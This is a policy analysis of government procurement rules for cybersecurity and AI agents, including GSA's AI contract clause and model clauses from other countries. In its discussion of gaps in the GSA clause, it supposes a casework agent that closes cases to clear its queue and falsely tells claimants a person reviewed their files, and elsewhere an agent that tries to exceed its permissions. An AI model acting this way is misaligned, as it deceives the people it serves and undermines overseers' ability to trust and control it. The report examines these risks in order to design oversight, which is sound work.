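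The main reason was the cost to small firms, which make up about three-quarters of the defence supply base. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) cites Small Business Administration estimates that a small firm could spend about $593,800 on compliance if it needed an outside assessment, and about $388,600 if it could assess itself. The difference, about $205,000, is a better guide to the price of independent checking than either total. The department's estimates for an assessment had been lower, from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type.

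By the Small Business Administration's figures, roughly two-thirds of the larger sum would remain even without an outside assessor. Much of that presumably pays for security that the DFARS clause already required. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that some critics do not separate the cost of assessment from the cost of the security itself. If a firm finds CMMC expensive because it never installed the controls, its complaint is about the clause. Still, $205,000 is a lot for a small machine shop, and a firm that cannot find an available assessor cannot win the contract, however much it is willing to spend.

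Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also said that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that the department wanted to move away from checks at a single point in time (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She is right that a firm can pass a check in March and be insecure by June. But a self-assessment is also a check at a single point in time, and it is done by someone who works for the firm.

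Travis argues in *The Cyber AB's Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC* that defence contractors have already shown that self-assessment does not work. He runs the body that accredits the assessors, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the Inspector General's findings support him. The present arrangement is somewhat stronger than the one the Inspector General examined in 2019, because contractors still have to post scores and make annual affirmations (Holland & Knight, 2026) and the government still plans to assess some firms itself.

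Industry sent the department more than 1,100 responses on reform, and over half supported the pause. By late October, the task force running the review had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### A signed form for secure software

The software attestation grew out of the discovery in 2020 that hackers had inserted malicious code into an update of SolarWinds' network software, and that federal agencies had installed it. Inspecting customers' networks would not easily have caught this. In May 2021 President Biden's executive order on cybersecurity directed agencies to buy software only from producers with secure development practices.

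OMB put this into effect in 2022 by requiring agencies to obtain a signed statement from a product's producer before using it. CISA published a common form for the statement in March 2024. On the form, a senior executive declared that the company followed certain practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, such as protecting the systems on which it built software and checking releases for vulnerabilities. A producer that lacked some of the practices could say which ones and submit a plan to adopt them, so the requirement was more flexible than CyberScoop's summary of it as a bar on buying from vendors that could not attest. A producer could also submit an assessment by a FedRAMP-accredited assessor instead of its own statement.

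This form was far cheaper for suppliers than FedRAMP or CMMC. It was short, and one copy could serve every agency. The main expense was the internal review that a careful executive would want before signing. The form gave agencies only the company's claim that it followed the practices, with no supporting evidence. In January 2025 President Biden ordered a change that would have required vendors to submit evidence for CISA to verify, but President Trump removed that requirement in June.

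The form stopped being compulsory on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) withdrew OMB's earlier policy as "unproven and burdensome" and told each agency to set requirements that matched its own risks. Agencies may still use the form, and may also require a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product, in their contracts.

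"Unproven" was a fair description of the form, which had been in use for less than two years. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether it made software safer. But Vought's memorandum cites no evidence that the form failed, or that agencies will do better on their own. A large department may have the specialists to design its own requirements, but a small benefits agency probably does not. Suppliers may not gain much either. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), written for government contractors, predicts more uncertainty now that each agency can set different requirements.

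### The proposed eight-hour rule

The 2021 executive order also led to a plan for a single incident-reporting duty across the government. In October 2023 the council that writes the FAR proposed that contractors report a security incident to CISA within eight hours of discovering that it might have occurred, and update the report every 72 hours until they had dealt with it. The rule would have covered contracts involving information and communications technology, including ordinary commercial products, so it would have closed the gap in the defence clause.

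Contractors objected that eight hours was too short to learn anything useful, and that a firm in the middle of an attack should not have to do paperwork. The requirement for updates partly answered these objections, since a first report can state only that something is wrong. Objections to other parts of the proposal were harder to answer, especially to the broad access it gave CISA and the FBI to a contractor's systems and staff.

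The comment period closed in February 2024, and the rule was still a proposal in April 2025, when Trump ordered the overhaul of the FAR. Under that order, officials were to keep only provisions required by statute or needed for sound procurement. The council had chosen the eight-hour deadline itself, without a statute requiring it, so the deadline was unlikely to be adopted after that. A buyer who wants rapid reports cannot count on a general rule and has to write the deadline into the contract, including any deadline specific to AI.

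### What a false statement can cost

A supplier that signs a false statement risks liability under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against defrauding the government. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A private person with inside knowledge can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. In October 2021 the Justice Department announced that it would use the act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

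| Company or institution | Settlement | What the government or a whistleblower alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million (2022) | Misrepresented its compliance with security requirements in defence and NASA contracts |
| Verizon Business Network Services | $4.1 million (2023) | Sold agencies an internet security service that lacked some required controls |
| Pennsylvania State University | $1.25 million (2024) | Lacked required controls on 15 defence and NASA contracts or subcontracts |
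| MORSECORP | $4.6 million (2025) | Lacked required controls and left a false security score uncorrected |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million (2025) | Used a non-compliant internal system for work on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts |
| Illumina | $9.8 million (2025) | Sold agencies genetic sequencing systems with security weaknesses |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 (2025) | Lacked basic protections in a laboratory and submitted a false security score |

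These seven settlements total about $38 million. A settlement is not a court finding that the allegations are true, and several of these defendants denied liability. The sums are small for a company like Raytheon, but not for a small contractor.

The case of MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, shows how inaccurate a self-assessment can be. In January 2021 the company posted a score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the correct score was minus 142, but it did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. An ordinary consultant found the 246-point error, which is a strong argument for having someone other than the supplier do the scoring.

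The False Claims Act usually depends on an insider who knows the truth and is willing to report it. A former employee brought the Aerojet case and received $2.61 million. Verizon, unusually, reported its own problem, and the government gave it credit for that. Cases also take years. The conduct in the Raytheon case ran from 2015 to 2021, and the settlement came in 2025, long after the company had used its statement of compliance to win and keep contracts. The threat of a lawsuit may make executives more careful about what they sign, but buyers cannot use it to identify which suppliers are lying now.

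It also works only if the statement is specific enough to be false. "Every account requires multifactor authentication" is either true or not. If the integrator in the benefits case signed a statement that its agent was "safe and reliable", a court would struggle to decide whether the integrator had lied. A statement that the agent has no permission to stop payments, or that the supplier ran a named test on a named version and got a certain result, would be much easier to enforce.

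### What carries over to AI agents

Much of an agent's safety depends on ordinary security controls, and the older assessment methods work well for these. An assessor can list the casework agent's accounts and check what each may open. The assessor can also log in with the agent's credentials, try to stop a payment and see whether the system refuses, and can check logs, encryption and the off-switch in similar ways. If the agent runs on a cloud service with FedRAMP certification, the agency can reuse the certification file instead of paying for the same inspection again.

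Self-attestation is adequate for facts that the supplier knows and an investigator could later confirm, such as which model version is running. An independent assessor is worth the money where the supplier has a reason to grade itself generously, as it does on any test that decides whether it gets paid. But the Pentagon could not find enough assessors for 110 well-known requirements, and people who can test agents are probably scarcer. A buyer that requires an outside assessment of every agent, including those that only sort files, will probably end up granting waivers. It would do better to reserve the assessors for agents that can affect people's money or rights.

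Central authorisation makes most sense for parts that many agencies share, such as the hosting or the underlying model. At the average cost providers reported to GAO, a FedRAMP-style approval would cost about half of one year's revenue from the integrator's $3 million contract. Split among twenty agencies, it would cost each about $77,500. The approval could not cover everything, though, because each agency gives its agent different tools, instructions and records.

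The timing of the checks needs more change. A three-year certificate suits a company's network better than an agent whose developer may replace the model several times in that period. FedRAMP classifies changes as routine, adaptive or transformative, which is a useful start, but the categories are based on the changes' effect on security. A security assessor might see a new model that uses the same accounts and encryption as a minor change, even if it handles doubtful letters quite differently.

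The older methods cannot assess an agent's behaviour. An assessor can directly inspect a control, such as whether an account has permission to stop payments. But whether the agent gives claimants the right appeal deadline depends on the letter, the case history and sometimes chance, so the assessor has to sample its work. At the casework agent's error rate of one action in a thousand, an assessor who examined 300 random actions would have about a 74% chance of finding no errors.

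## The United States federal clause for language models and agents

GSAR 552.239-7001 is the closest thing to a standard US contract clause for AI agents. The General Services Administration (GSA) uses the GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) to add its own contract rules to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. GSA published drafts of the clause in March and June 2026, and the final text took effect on 19 October. It is mainly a data-protection clause for products built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most agents. It also gives the buyer the right to test the product, be told about harmful changes and suspend use.

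GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its standing regulation for a whole category of contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the deviation works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, for which GSA has given no dates. Contracting officers could use the text from its release at the end of September, and may also add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, adds that GSA scheduled the clause for the 6 November update of the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies place orders. A benefits agency that ordered its casework agent from the updated Schedule would get the clause without having to draft it.

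### Three versions in seven months

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared on 6 March and covered all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". It gave the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing to produce outputs based on the supplier's discretionary policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) placed the draft in the aftermath of the government's break with Anthropic.

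For agents, the ban on refusals was probably the more dangerous term. Developers train models to decline some tasks and to ask before doing others. If the model inside the casework agent had followed its developer's policy and declined to send a thousand repayment demands until a caseworker confirmed them, that precaution might have put the integrator in breach of contract.

The March draft would also have overridden sellers' commercial terms, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) warned. Sellers initially had two weeks to comment. At their request, GSA moved the deadline from 20 March to 3 April and took the clause out of its next Schedule update, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

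GSA's redraft of 17 June, renamed "Basic Safeguarding of Data Within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", had a narrower purpose. It applied only where a language model would process government data, and it dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals. EPIC, a privacy group that commented jointly with other civil society organisations, considered the redraft substantially better. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists two gains for contractors, an exemption for trade secrets and a chance to fix a breach before the government could terminate a contract for cause.

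GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and revised the text again. It does not plan to publish a marked-up comparison. In the July edition of *RGO-2026-01* (2026), the memo that collects GSA's deviations, the agency instead encourages readers to compare the old and new text with AI tools.

| Term | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
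| Licence to use | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals based on the supplier's policies | Both terms removed | Both terms still absent |
| Notice of problems | Several incident deadlines, from one hour to 72 hours | 72 hours for any known failure to comply | 72 hours for a material violation |
| Government testing | Assessment of compliance | Automated assessments without warning | Automated assessments, including of the system as deployed |
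| Suspension | Until the government is satisfied | Until the supplier fixes the performance issues | At any time |
| Supplier's share of decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A percentage cap that the contracting officer fills in | At most 25% of the affected order |

### Which products and suppliers the clause covers

The final clause expressly covers agentic systems, alongside chatbots, generative assistants and document tools that use a language model. It applies when the language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The casework agent meets both conditions because it reads claimants' letters and writes replies. The clause would not normally cover a chatbot that the integrator's programmers used internally while building the agent.

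Industry objected most to the flowdown terms. In June, GSA tied them to a company's role in the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (2026) that the duties would reach developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including firms that had not signed the prime contract.

The flowdown could not work for many open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for anyone to download. A developer may not know that an integrator has downloaded its model, and the two have no negotiated contract that could include federal terms. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flowdown unworkable for these developers. In its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT asked GSA to exclude developers that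 host nothing for the government. Nvidia, which publishes open models, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

GSA largely accepted Nvidia's principle. The final clause flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data and work on the design, development, deployment, operation or monitoring of the AI. A prime contractor also need not pass down the terms on foreign ownership and control for a "fully open" model, whose architecture, parameters, code and training data are all public, or for other open-source components. This exception does not cover models that publish only their parameters, which include many popular downloadable models, so GSA has met only part of the objection.

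The new rule is sensible for protecting data but less helpful for safety. If the integrator sends each claimant's letter to the developer's servers for the model to read, the clause applies to the developer because it handles government data. If the integrator instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer never sees the letters and has no obligations under the clause. Yet the developer may still be the first to learn that the model tends to misread dates. Since nobody can impose federal terms on the developer of a model that is free to download, the agency has to make the integrator responsible for testing the model and for keeping track of the faults that the developer and other users report publicly.

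The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) raised the related problem that integrators cannot control the underlying model. In response, GSA required the prime contractor, which remains responsible for carrying out the clause, to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. The contractor demonstrates those efforts with its flowdown terms, signed statements from subcontractors and records of its checks. This evidence is largely self-attestation, with the same weaknesses that the Pentagon found in its contractors' security scores.

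The paperwork is also a greater burden for small firms, as both PSC and ACT complained. If it cost $30,000 a year, that would be 1% of the integrator's $3 million contract but 10% of a $300,000 one. PSC had asked for a phased start. GSA published the final text on 28 September and made it mandatory three weeks later, which left little time for a firm that has to renegotiate with several suppliers. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

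### What triggers the 72-hour notice

GSA's clause requires the contractor to notify the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract, within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. This trigger differs from the one in the defence clause on cyber incidents. An event that harms somebody without violating GSA's clause does not require this notice.

GSA narrowed the notice trigger as it revised the text. The March draft had separate deadlines for incidents. The June draft required notice of any known non-adherence, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Limiting notice to "material" non-adherence spares contracting officers trivial notices, but lets the supplier make the first judgement about whether its own breach was serious.

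Suppose the casework agent sends medical letters to an outside translation service that the contract does not authorise. The June draft prohibited transfers of government data to unauthorised parties, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Under a clause with that prohibition, the integrator would probably have to report the transfer within 72 hours.

Suppose the agent gives 200 claimants the wrong deadline for an appeal. Every letter went to the right person, so no data has leaked. The clause's accuracy requirement is only "reasonable efforts" in designing, training and configuring the model. The integrator could fairly conclude that it has committed no violation and owes no notice, even though the claimants may lose their right to appeal.

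### Notice of changes and replacement models

The contractor must also report, within seven calendar days, any material change to the product that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the outputs less accurate or truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects it found (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). This is one of the clause's most useful terms for agents because it covers changes in behaviour as well as in security.

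The seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may hear about it long after it takes effect. The casework agent takes about 4,000 actions a day, or 28,000 a week. If an update doubled its error rate from one to two in a thousand, it would make about 56 errors during the notice period instead of 28. That excludes errors made before the contractor identified the change. A contractor that never retests its agent after an update might not notice the change, so the notice period would never start.

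Some important changes may also escape this notice because they make the product better. If the integrator gave the casework agent a tool for editing bank details, the agent's accuracy and guardrails might stay the same, but its next mistake could do much more damage.

GSA treats the replacement of a whole model separately. Before retiring or replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor while the old model still runs. The agency should get at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. During that time, an agency that has prepared a set of old cases can run both models on it and compare the results.

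The duty is weaker when another company controls the retirement date, as it does in the benefits case. The integrator then has five business days to pass on the developer's notice, and must make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models on 30 November. An integrator that used all five business days would have told its customer on 7 October, leaving 54 of the 61 days. That is enough for a 30-day trial if the successor is already available, but an agency that finds a serious problem in the last week will have little time to choose another model.

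### Testing, suspension and the cost of leaving

The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. It may also run its own benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, on the system as the supplier has deployed and configured it. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for this. Zava points out that a demonstration on a separate copy of the model would not show a buyer how the service it uses behaves. Testing the deployed system matters even more for an agent, because so much depends on its scaffold.

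Testing a live agent is harder than testing a live chatbot. An agency can ask a chatbot test questions and discard the answers, but the casework agent might respond to test letters by editing real records and sending real replies. The agency would therefore need to use invented claimants or an isolated copy with the same configuration. The clause gives the government a right to test but does not require it to, and an agency without a set of test cases will gain little from that right.

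GSA has also kept a politically disputed subject for assessment, "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, says that testing for bias is reasonable but that nobody knows exactly what this phrase covers. She worries that officials could reject a supplier by calling its outputs ideological. An agency could reduce that risk by publishing its tests and pass marks before it sees the results.

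The final clause gives the government an equally broad power to suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft linked suspension to performance issues. The broader wording is better for safety, because a buyer that sees an agent behaving strangely should be able to stop it before proving who is at fault, but it also leaves more room for arbitrary decisions. The right to suspend is of little use unless the agency has a plan for handling the agent's work. In the benefits case, it would have to find people to handle about 900 cases every working day.

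If the government terminates a contract for cause (because of the supplier's failure), it may have to pay to take the system out of service. The March draft would have made contractors liable for "reasonable decommissioning costs" after a termination over political bias, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). The June draft added a cap, with the percentage left for the contracting officer to fill in, according to PilieroMazza (2026). GSA has now set the cap at 25% of the affected order.

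On a $3 million order for the casework agent, the integrator would pay at most $750,000. If removing the agent cost $1 million, the agency would pay the remaining $250,000. A cap makes the risk easier to insure and probably keeps smaller bidders in the market. But under the $1 deals of 2025, the same cap would have limited the supplier's liability to 25 cents.

At the end of the contract, the supplier must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned model weights, indexes and caches, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects claimants' privacy, but an agency that plans to move two years of case history to another supplier's agent must give that direction before the data is deleted.

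### What an agency still has to add for an agent

Most of the clause would be worded the same for a product that could only answer questions. Wiley, Will and Zava together describe most of its main terms, and none of them mentions limits on which tools an agent may use or which records it may change, or approval gates, where an agent must wait for a named person before acting. As far as these accounts show, an integrator could comply with the clause while selling an agent that stops payments without a person's approval.

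For agentic systems, the clause requires the contractor to supply a summary of the agent's recorded intermediate actions, the sources it retrieved, decisions to route work between models, and any access by human reviewers. The agency must be able to obtain this summary and an administrative audit trail through a documented interface. If the product lacks a required capability when the government awards the contract, the contractor may develop it on a best-efforts basis and offer a temporary substitute.

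A caseworker could learn from such a summary that the agent changed a claimant's address after reading a letter about her two-week visit to her sister. The duty applies only "to the extent" that the system performs and records these functions, so there is nothing to summarise if the scaffold does not record an action. A buyer that wants every edit and sent message in the log must also require the system to record them. The clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but an accurate list of actions can still establish what the agent did.

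The summary could be sensitive, because an outsider would learn a lot about how the agency looks for fraud from a log of which claims the agent flagged. The final clause's new definition of "government usage context" fits this case. It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University who had proposed a similar test at GSA's listening session in July, welcomed the clearer boundary.

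The clause also appears not to cover testing before the award. It binds only the winning bidder, so an agency that wants to compare bidders' agents has to include the test in its solicitation.

The clause's most serious omission is misbehaviour that breaks no data rule. An agent might close cases to clear its queue or tell claimants that a person had reviewed their files when nobody had. The seven-day notice might apply if a model change caused this, but if the agent had behaved that way since its first day, there would be no change to report and probably no violation of the clause. The agency would have to discover the problem in the logs or hear about it from claimants.

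An agency can add its own terms on all these points. The clause overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, so a vendor cannot use its standard licence to cancel the notices or the testing rights. This precedence does not cover duties the clause does not create, so a limit on autonomy needs its own wording in the order, placed where it takes precedence over the vendor's licence.

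### How the White House memos fit around the clause

The clause binds suppliers on GSA contracts. OMB memos bind the agencies, whichever contract they use, and supply some of what the clause lacks. The two main memos, both dated 3 April 2025, are M-25-21, which covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, which covers how they buy it.

For high-impact AI, M-25-21 requires agencies to test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. These requirements suit an agent much better than anything in GSA's clause, but the casework agent might fall outside the narrow definition of high impact.

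OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) requires contracts for high-impact uses of AI to ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices. It applies to solicitations issued from the end of September 2025 and to older contracts renewed after that date. When practicable, the agency must disclose in the solicitation whether it expects a high-impact use, so that bidders know what documentation they must provide.

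M-25-22 also requires agencies to test bidders' products "to the greatest extent practicable". After the award, the contract must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For its own evaluations, the agency must use data that it has defined, that the vendor cannot see and that resembles the real work as closely as possible. Hiding the data helps prevent the vendor from tuning its product to the test. If the benefits agency kept 500 old letters secret and ran them through the agent each quarter, it could detect a decline in performance that the integrator had missed or not reported.

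The memo therefore partly fills the gap in pre-award testing, and it gives the agency a reason to build the test cases needed to exercise GSA's testing right. Its weakness is that the duty falls on the agency, so the supplier has not broken any promise if officials decide that a test is not practicable. The memo also leaves the content of the tests to each agency. An agency could comply by testing only the quality of an agent's letters, without checking what happens when the agent tries to exceed its permissions.

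The third memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, is the reason GSA's drafts contained political language. It implements President Trump's order that agencies buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. EPIC and its partners objected that developers could not reliably build or measure such neutrality. Tillipman considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable, and welcomed GSA's removal of most of it. GSA could hardly drop the subject completely while the order stands, and the final clause still requires suppliers to provide related documents and testing methods on request.

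Defence contracts follow a different policy. M-25-22 exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI that agencies acquire as a component of a national security system. In January, Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. A Pentagon office that orders an agent from GSA's Schedule could therefore receive GSA's clause with the underlying contract and then add, in its own order, much the same licence that GSA removed in June.

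## Model AI clauses in Europe, Australia, Canada and local government

A buyer that wants more than GSA's clause can borrow wording from elsewhere. Australia and the European Union have published model clauses for AI, and a coalition of American local governments has written its own. Britain and Canada have guidance and rules that buyers can turn into contract terms. Most of these texts assume that AI produces something for a person to use, such as a score, a draft or a recommendation. An agent also takes actions, such as sending a letter or editing a record, so a buyer has to check whether each duty still works when no person reviews the AI's output before it takes effect.

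### Australia's contract template

The most detailed text comes from the Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the Australian government on technology purchases. Its *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* is a complete contract of more than 170 pages for AI that a supplier delivers as a cloud service. The agency had already released a shorter set of AI clauses, which the template builds on, according to techpartner.news' *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations*. Federal agencies do not have to use either text, but Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *New model clauses for AI*, expected other customers to follow the shorter set at least in part.

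The template has two sets of AI clauses. The off-the-shelf set suits a product that the buyer adapts itself. It does not require the seller to oversee the buyer's refinements, so an agency whose staff build agents from a standard tool would have to monitor those agents itself. The full-service set suits a product that the seller also integrates, configures and monitors, so the benefits agency would need that set.

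The seller must notify the buyer immediately of any AI incident or AI hazard. The buyer can add other triggers, including unintended and unpredicted behaviour that harms a government service. This optional trigger suits an agent much better than GSA's "material violation". It would cover the 200 letters with the wrong appeal deadline, and probably the address that the agent changed because a claimant was visiting her sister.

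Both sets require a "circuit-breaker" that lets the buyer stop the system immediately. The off-the-shelf set also requires the seller to stop the system whenever the seller learns of an incident or hazard. The casework agent makes about 120 errors a month, or five or six each working day, so it would hardly run if each error counted as an incident. The automatic stop is optional in the full-service set. A seller that expects a stop to cause worse, irreversible harm must contact the buyer immediately to agree on what to do. Agents need this exception more than chatbots because a stop may interrupt an agent halfway through a batch of letters and record changes.

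The template is weaker on human oversight. Officials must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, which works when the casework agent proposes stopping a payment but not when it has already posted a letter. The drafting notes suggest reminding users to check outputs critically or giving them several outputs to choose from, which suits a drafting tool better than a casework agent. However, the full-service set requires the seller to follow any technical measures in the specification, so the agency could list its approval gates there.

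The full-service set requires the seller to test the system regularly, and to do so on the buyer's own systems if the buyer asks. The buyer can also reserve the right to withdraw after a trial without proving that the system failed. According to the notes, an acceptance test under a related government purchasing panel lasts 45 days by default. In 45 days at full workload, the casework agent would take about 180,000 actions and make about 180 errors, enough for a reasonable estimate of its error rate.

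One clause is too strict because it requires the seller to ensure that the system "does not cause harm to any person", with no allowance for a normal rate of error. The casework agent would probably put the seller in breach in its first weeks. A careful bidder would strike out the clause or charge for the risk, and an agency that signed it would be unlikely to enforce it every time. A maximum error rate for each kind of action would be easier to price and check.

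Whether a model change needs approval depends heavily on the specification. The seller needs written approval for any change that would take the model outside the agreed requirements, such as a change in country of origin, ownership or data location. If the benefits agency specified only the developer and the hosting location, the seller could switch to a new version from the same developer without approval, unless the agency had also specified the exact version. An optional clause requires the seller to keep earlier versions of the system and roll back to one on request, but an integrator that rents its model can promise this only for as long as the developer keeps the old model running.

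The system must also log its decisions and outputs automatically, and the buyer can ask for access in real time. A change of address is arguably a decision. It is less clear whether the term covers opening a file or trying and failing to stop a payment, both of which an investigator would want in the log.

Under the template, if a seller makes users click "I agree" to its own terms, those terms have no effect. GSA's order of precedence leaves this problem unresolved.

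Australian agencies have some binding duties of their own. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2025), a policy in effect since 15 December 2025 requires agencies to assess the impact of AI uses, and to have an accountable officer and a register entry for each use. The Digital Transformation Agency published a procurement guide and checklist at the same time.

### The European model clauses

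The EU's clauses come from the Community of Practice on Public Procurement of AI, a group of public buyers and experts. It published a draft in September 2023 and an update on 5 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary. Any public body that buys AI from an outside supplier may use the clauses. The Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* quotes a description of them as "a voluntary tool, not an official EU legislative document", and notes that the EU's AI Act does not require their use.

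The full version follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, automatic logs, accuracy, and human overseers who can intervene or stop the system. The Act counts AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits as high-risk, so a European benefits agency would probably start from the full version. Its integrator might argue that the casework agent falls under the Act's exceptions for some preparatory tasks because it only prepares decisions for officials. As with the American definition of high impact, the agency can avoid that argument by writing the duties into its contract. It can also make them apply from the day of signature, while the Act takes effect in stages.

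The Act's definition of AI is helpful for agents because it covers systems whose decisions influence "virtual environments", which would include a case file. But an integrator cannot tell from the requirements for a stop button and general oversight which actions must wait for a caseworker.

Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, found that the 2025 update was minor and almost entirely limited to matching references to the final Act. He also complained that the commentary does little to explain how the clauses fit with the rest of a contract. That is a serious gap, because a testing duty achieves little if the payment terms let the supplier collect its money before the test. Oregon State Bar, by contrast, worries that even the light version may be excessive for many purchases. Both criticisms can be right, since the clauses are too long for an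 agent that sorts files but leave out too much for one that handles benefits.

### Britain and Canada

Britain has no single AI law and relies mainly on existing rules and guidance, such as the government's AI Playbook. The Playbook takes officials through an AI project stage by stage, and Markham turns it into a small set of documents for a purchase. Besides the realistic acceptance test and the agreed plan for updates, these include a one-page brief stating the error levels the buyer will accept and a way for people to have an output reviewed. None of this binds a supplier until the buyer writes it into the contract.

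Markham also suggests that liability should follow practical control. For a casework agent, this means that the agency should carry more of the risk of a wrong edit to bank details if its own staff gave the agent the power to make such edits than if the integrator had switched that power on by default.

A separate, narrower British procurement policy note on AI lists questions buyers can ask to find out whether bidders used AI to write their tenders or plan to use it in the service.

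Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. Before a system goes live, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive affects suppliers indirectly, because a department that buys proprietary software must keep the right to access and test it, and so needs a supplier that will agree.

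The directive covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. It would therefore apply to a Canadian casework agent that only proposed stopping payments, whereas a similar American agent might fall outside the federal rules for high-impact AI. The directive is weaker on routine work such as correcting an address, which is hardly an administrative decision, though a wrong correction can stop a claimant from receiving her payment notice. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) recommends the Canadian assessment to American states as a proven template but cites no results from it.

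### The GovAI Coalition's documents

The city of San José, California, launched the GovAI Coalition in 2023 so that local governments could share their work on AI. Kim and Kesari count more than 3,000 members from 900 government agencies. Vendors may not sit on the coalition's procurement committee. In April 2026, San José's council approved making the coalition an independent non-profit.

Its two main purchasing documents are the AI FactSheet and the Vendor Agreement. The FactSheet is a questionnaire in which the vendor describes its training data, test conditions, performance and update procedures. The Vendor Agreement is a contract addendum that requires the vendor to have an incident response plan, remedy incidents, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance, according to *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues,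 2024). Both documents are voluntary, and most cities in the study planned to use only the parts that mattered most to them.

The FactSheet depends on the vendor's honesty, and *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines how useful vendors' self-reports are for vetting public-sector AI. The FactSheet also focuses on the model, so an integrator could fill it in accurately for the model inside the casework agent without telling the agency which records the agent can change.

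| Text | Status | Testing and human oversight | Incidents and logs | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian template | Optional for federal agencies | Seller tests the system; officials can override outputs and stop it | Immediate notice; automatic logs | Approval if the model departs from the specification; optional roll-back |
| EU clauses, full version | Voluntary for public buyers | AI Act rules on accuracy and human oversight | AI Act rules on automatic logs | AI Act rules on substantial modifications |
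| UK AI Playbook, in Markham's reading | Guidance | Acceptance test that reflects real use; a route for reviewing outputs | Incident terms left to the contract | Joint plan for releasing and checking updates |
| Canadian directive | Binding on federal departments | Tests before launch; a person decides at the two highest levels | Records of decisions; a right to inspect the supplier's software | New assessment when functions or scope change |
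| GovAI Coalition documents | Voluntary | Vendor reports its test conditions and results | Incident response plan; a means of monitoring and audit | Vendor describes its update procedures |

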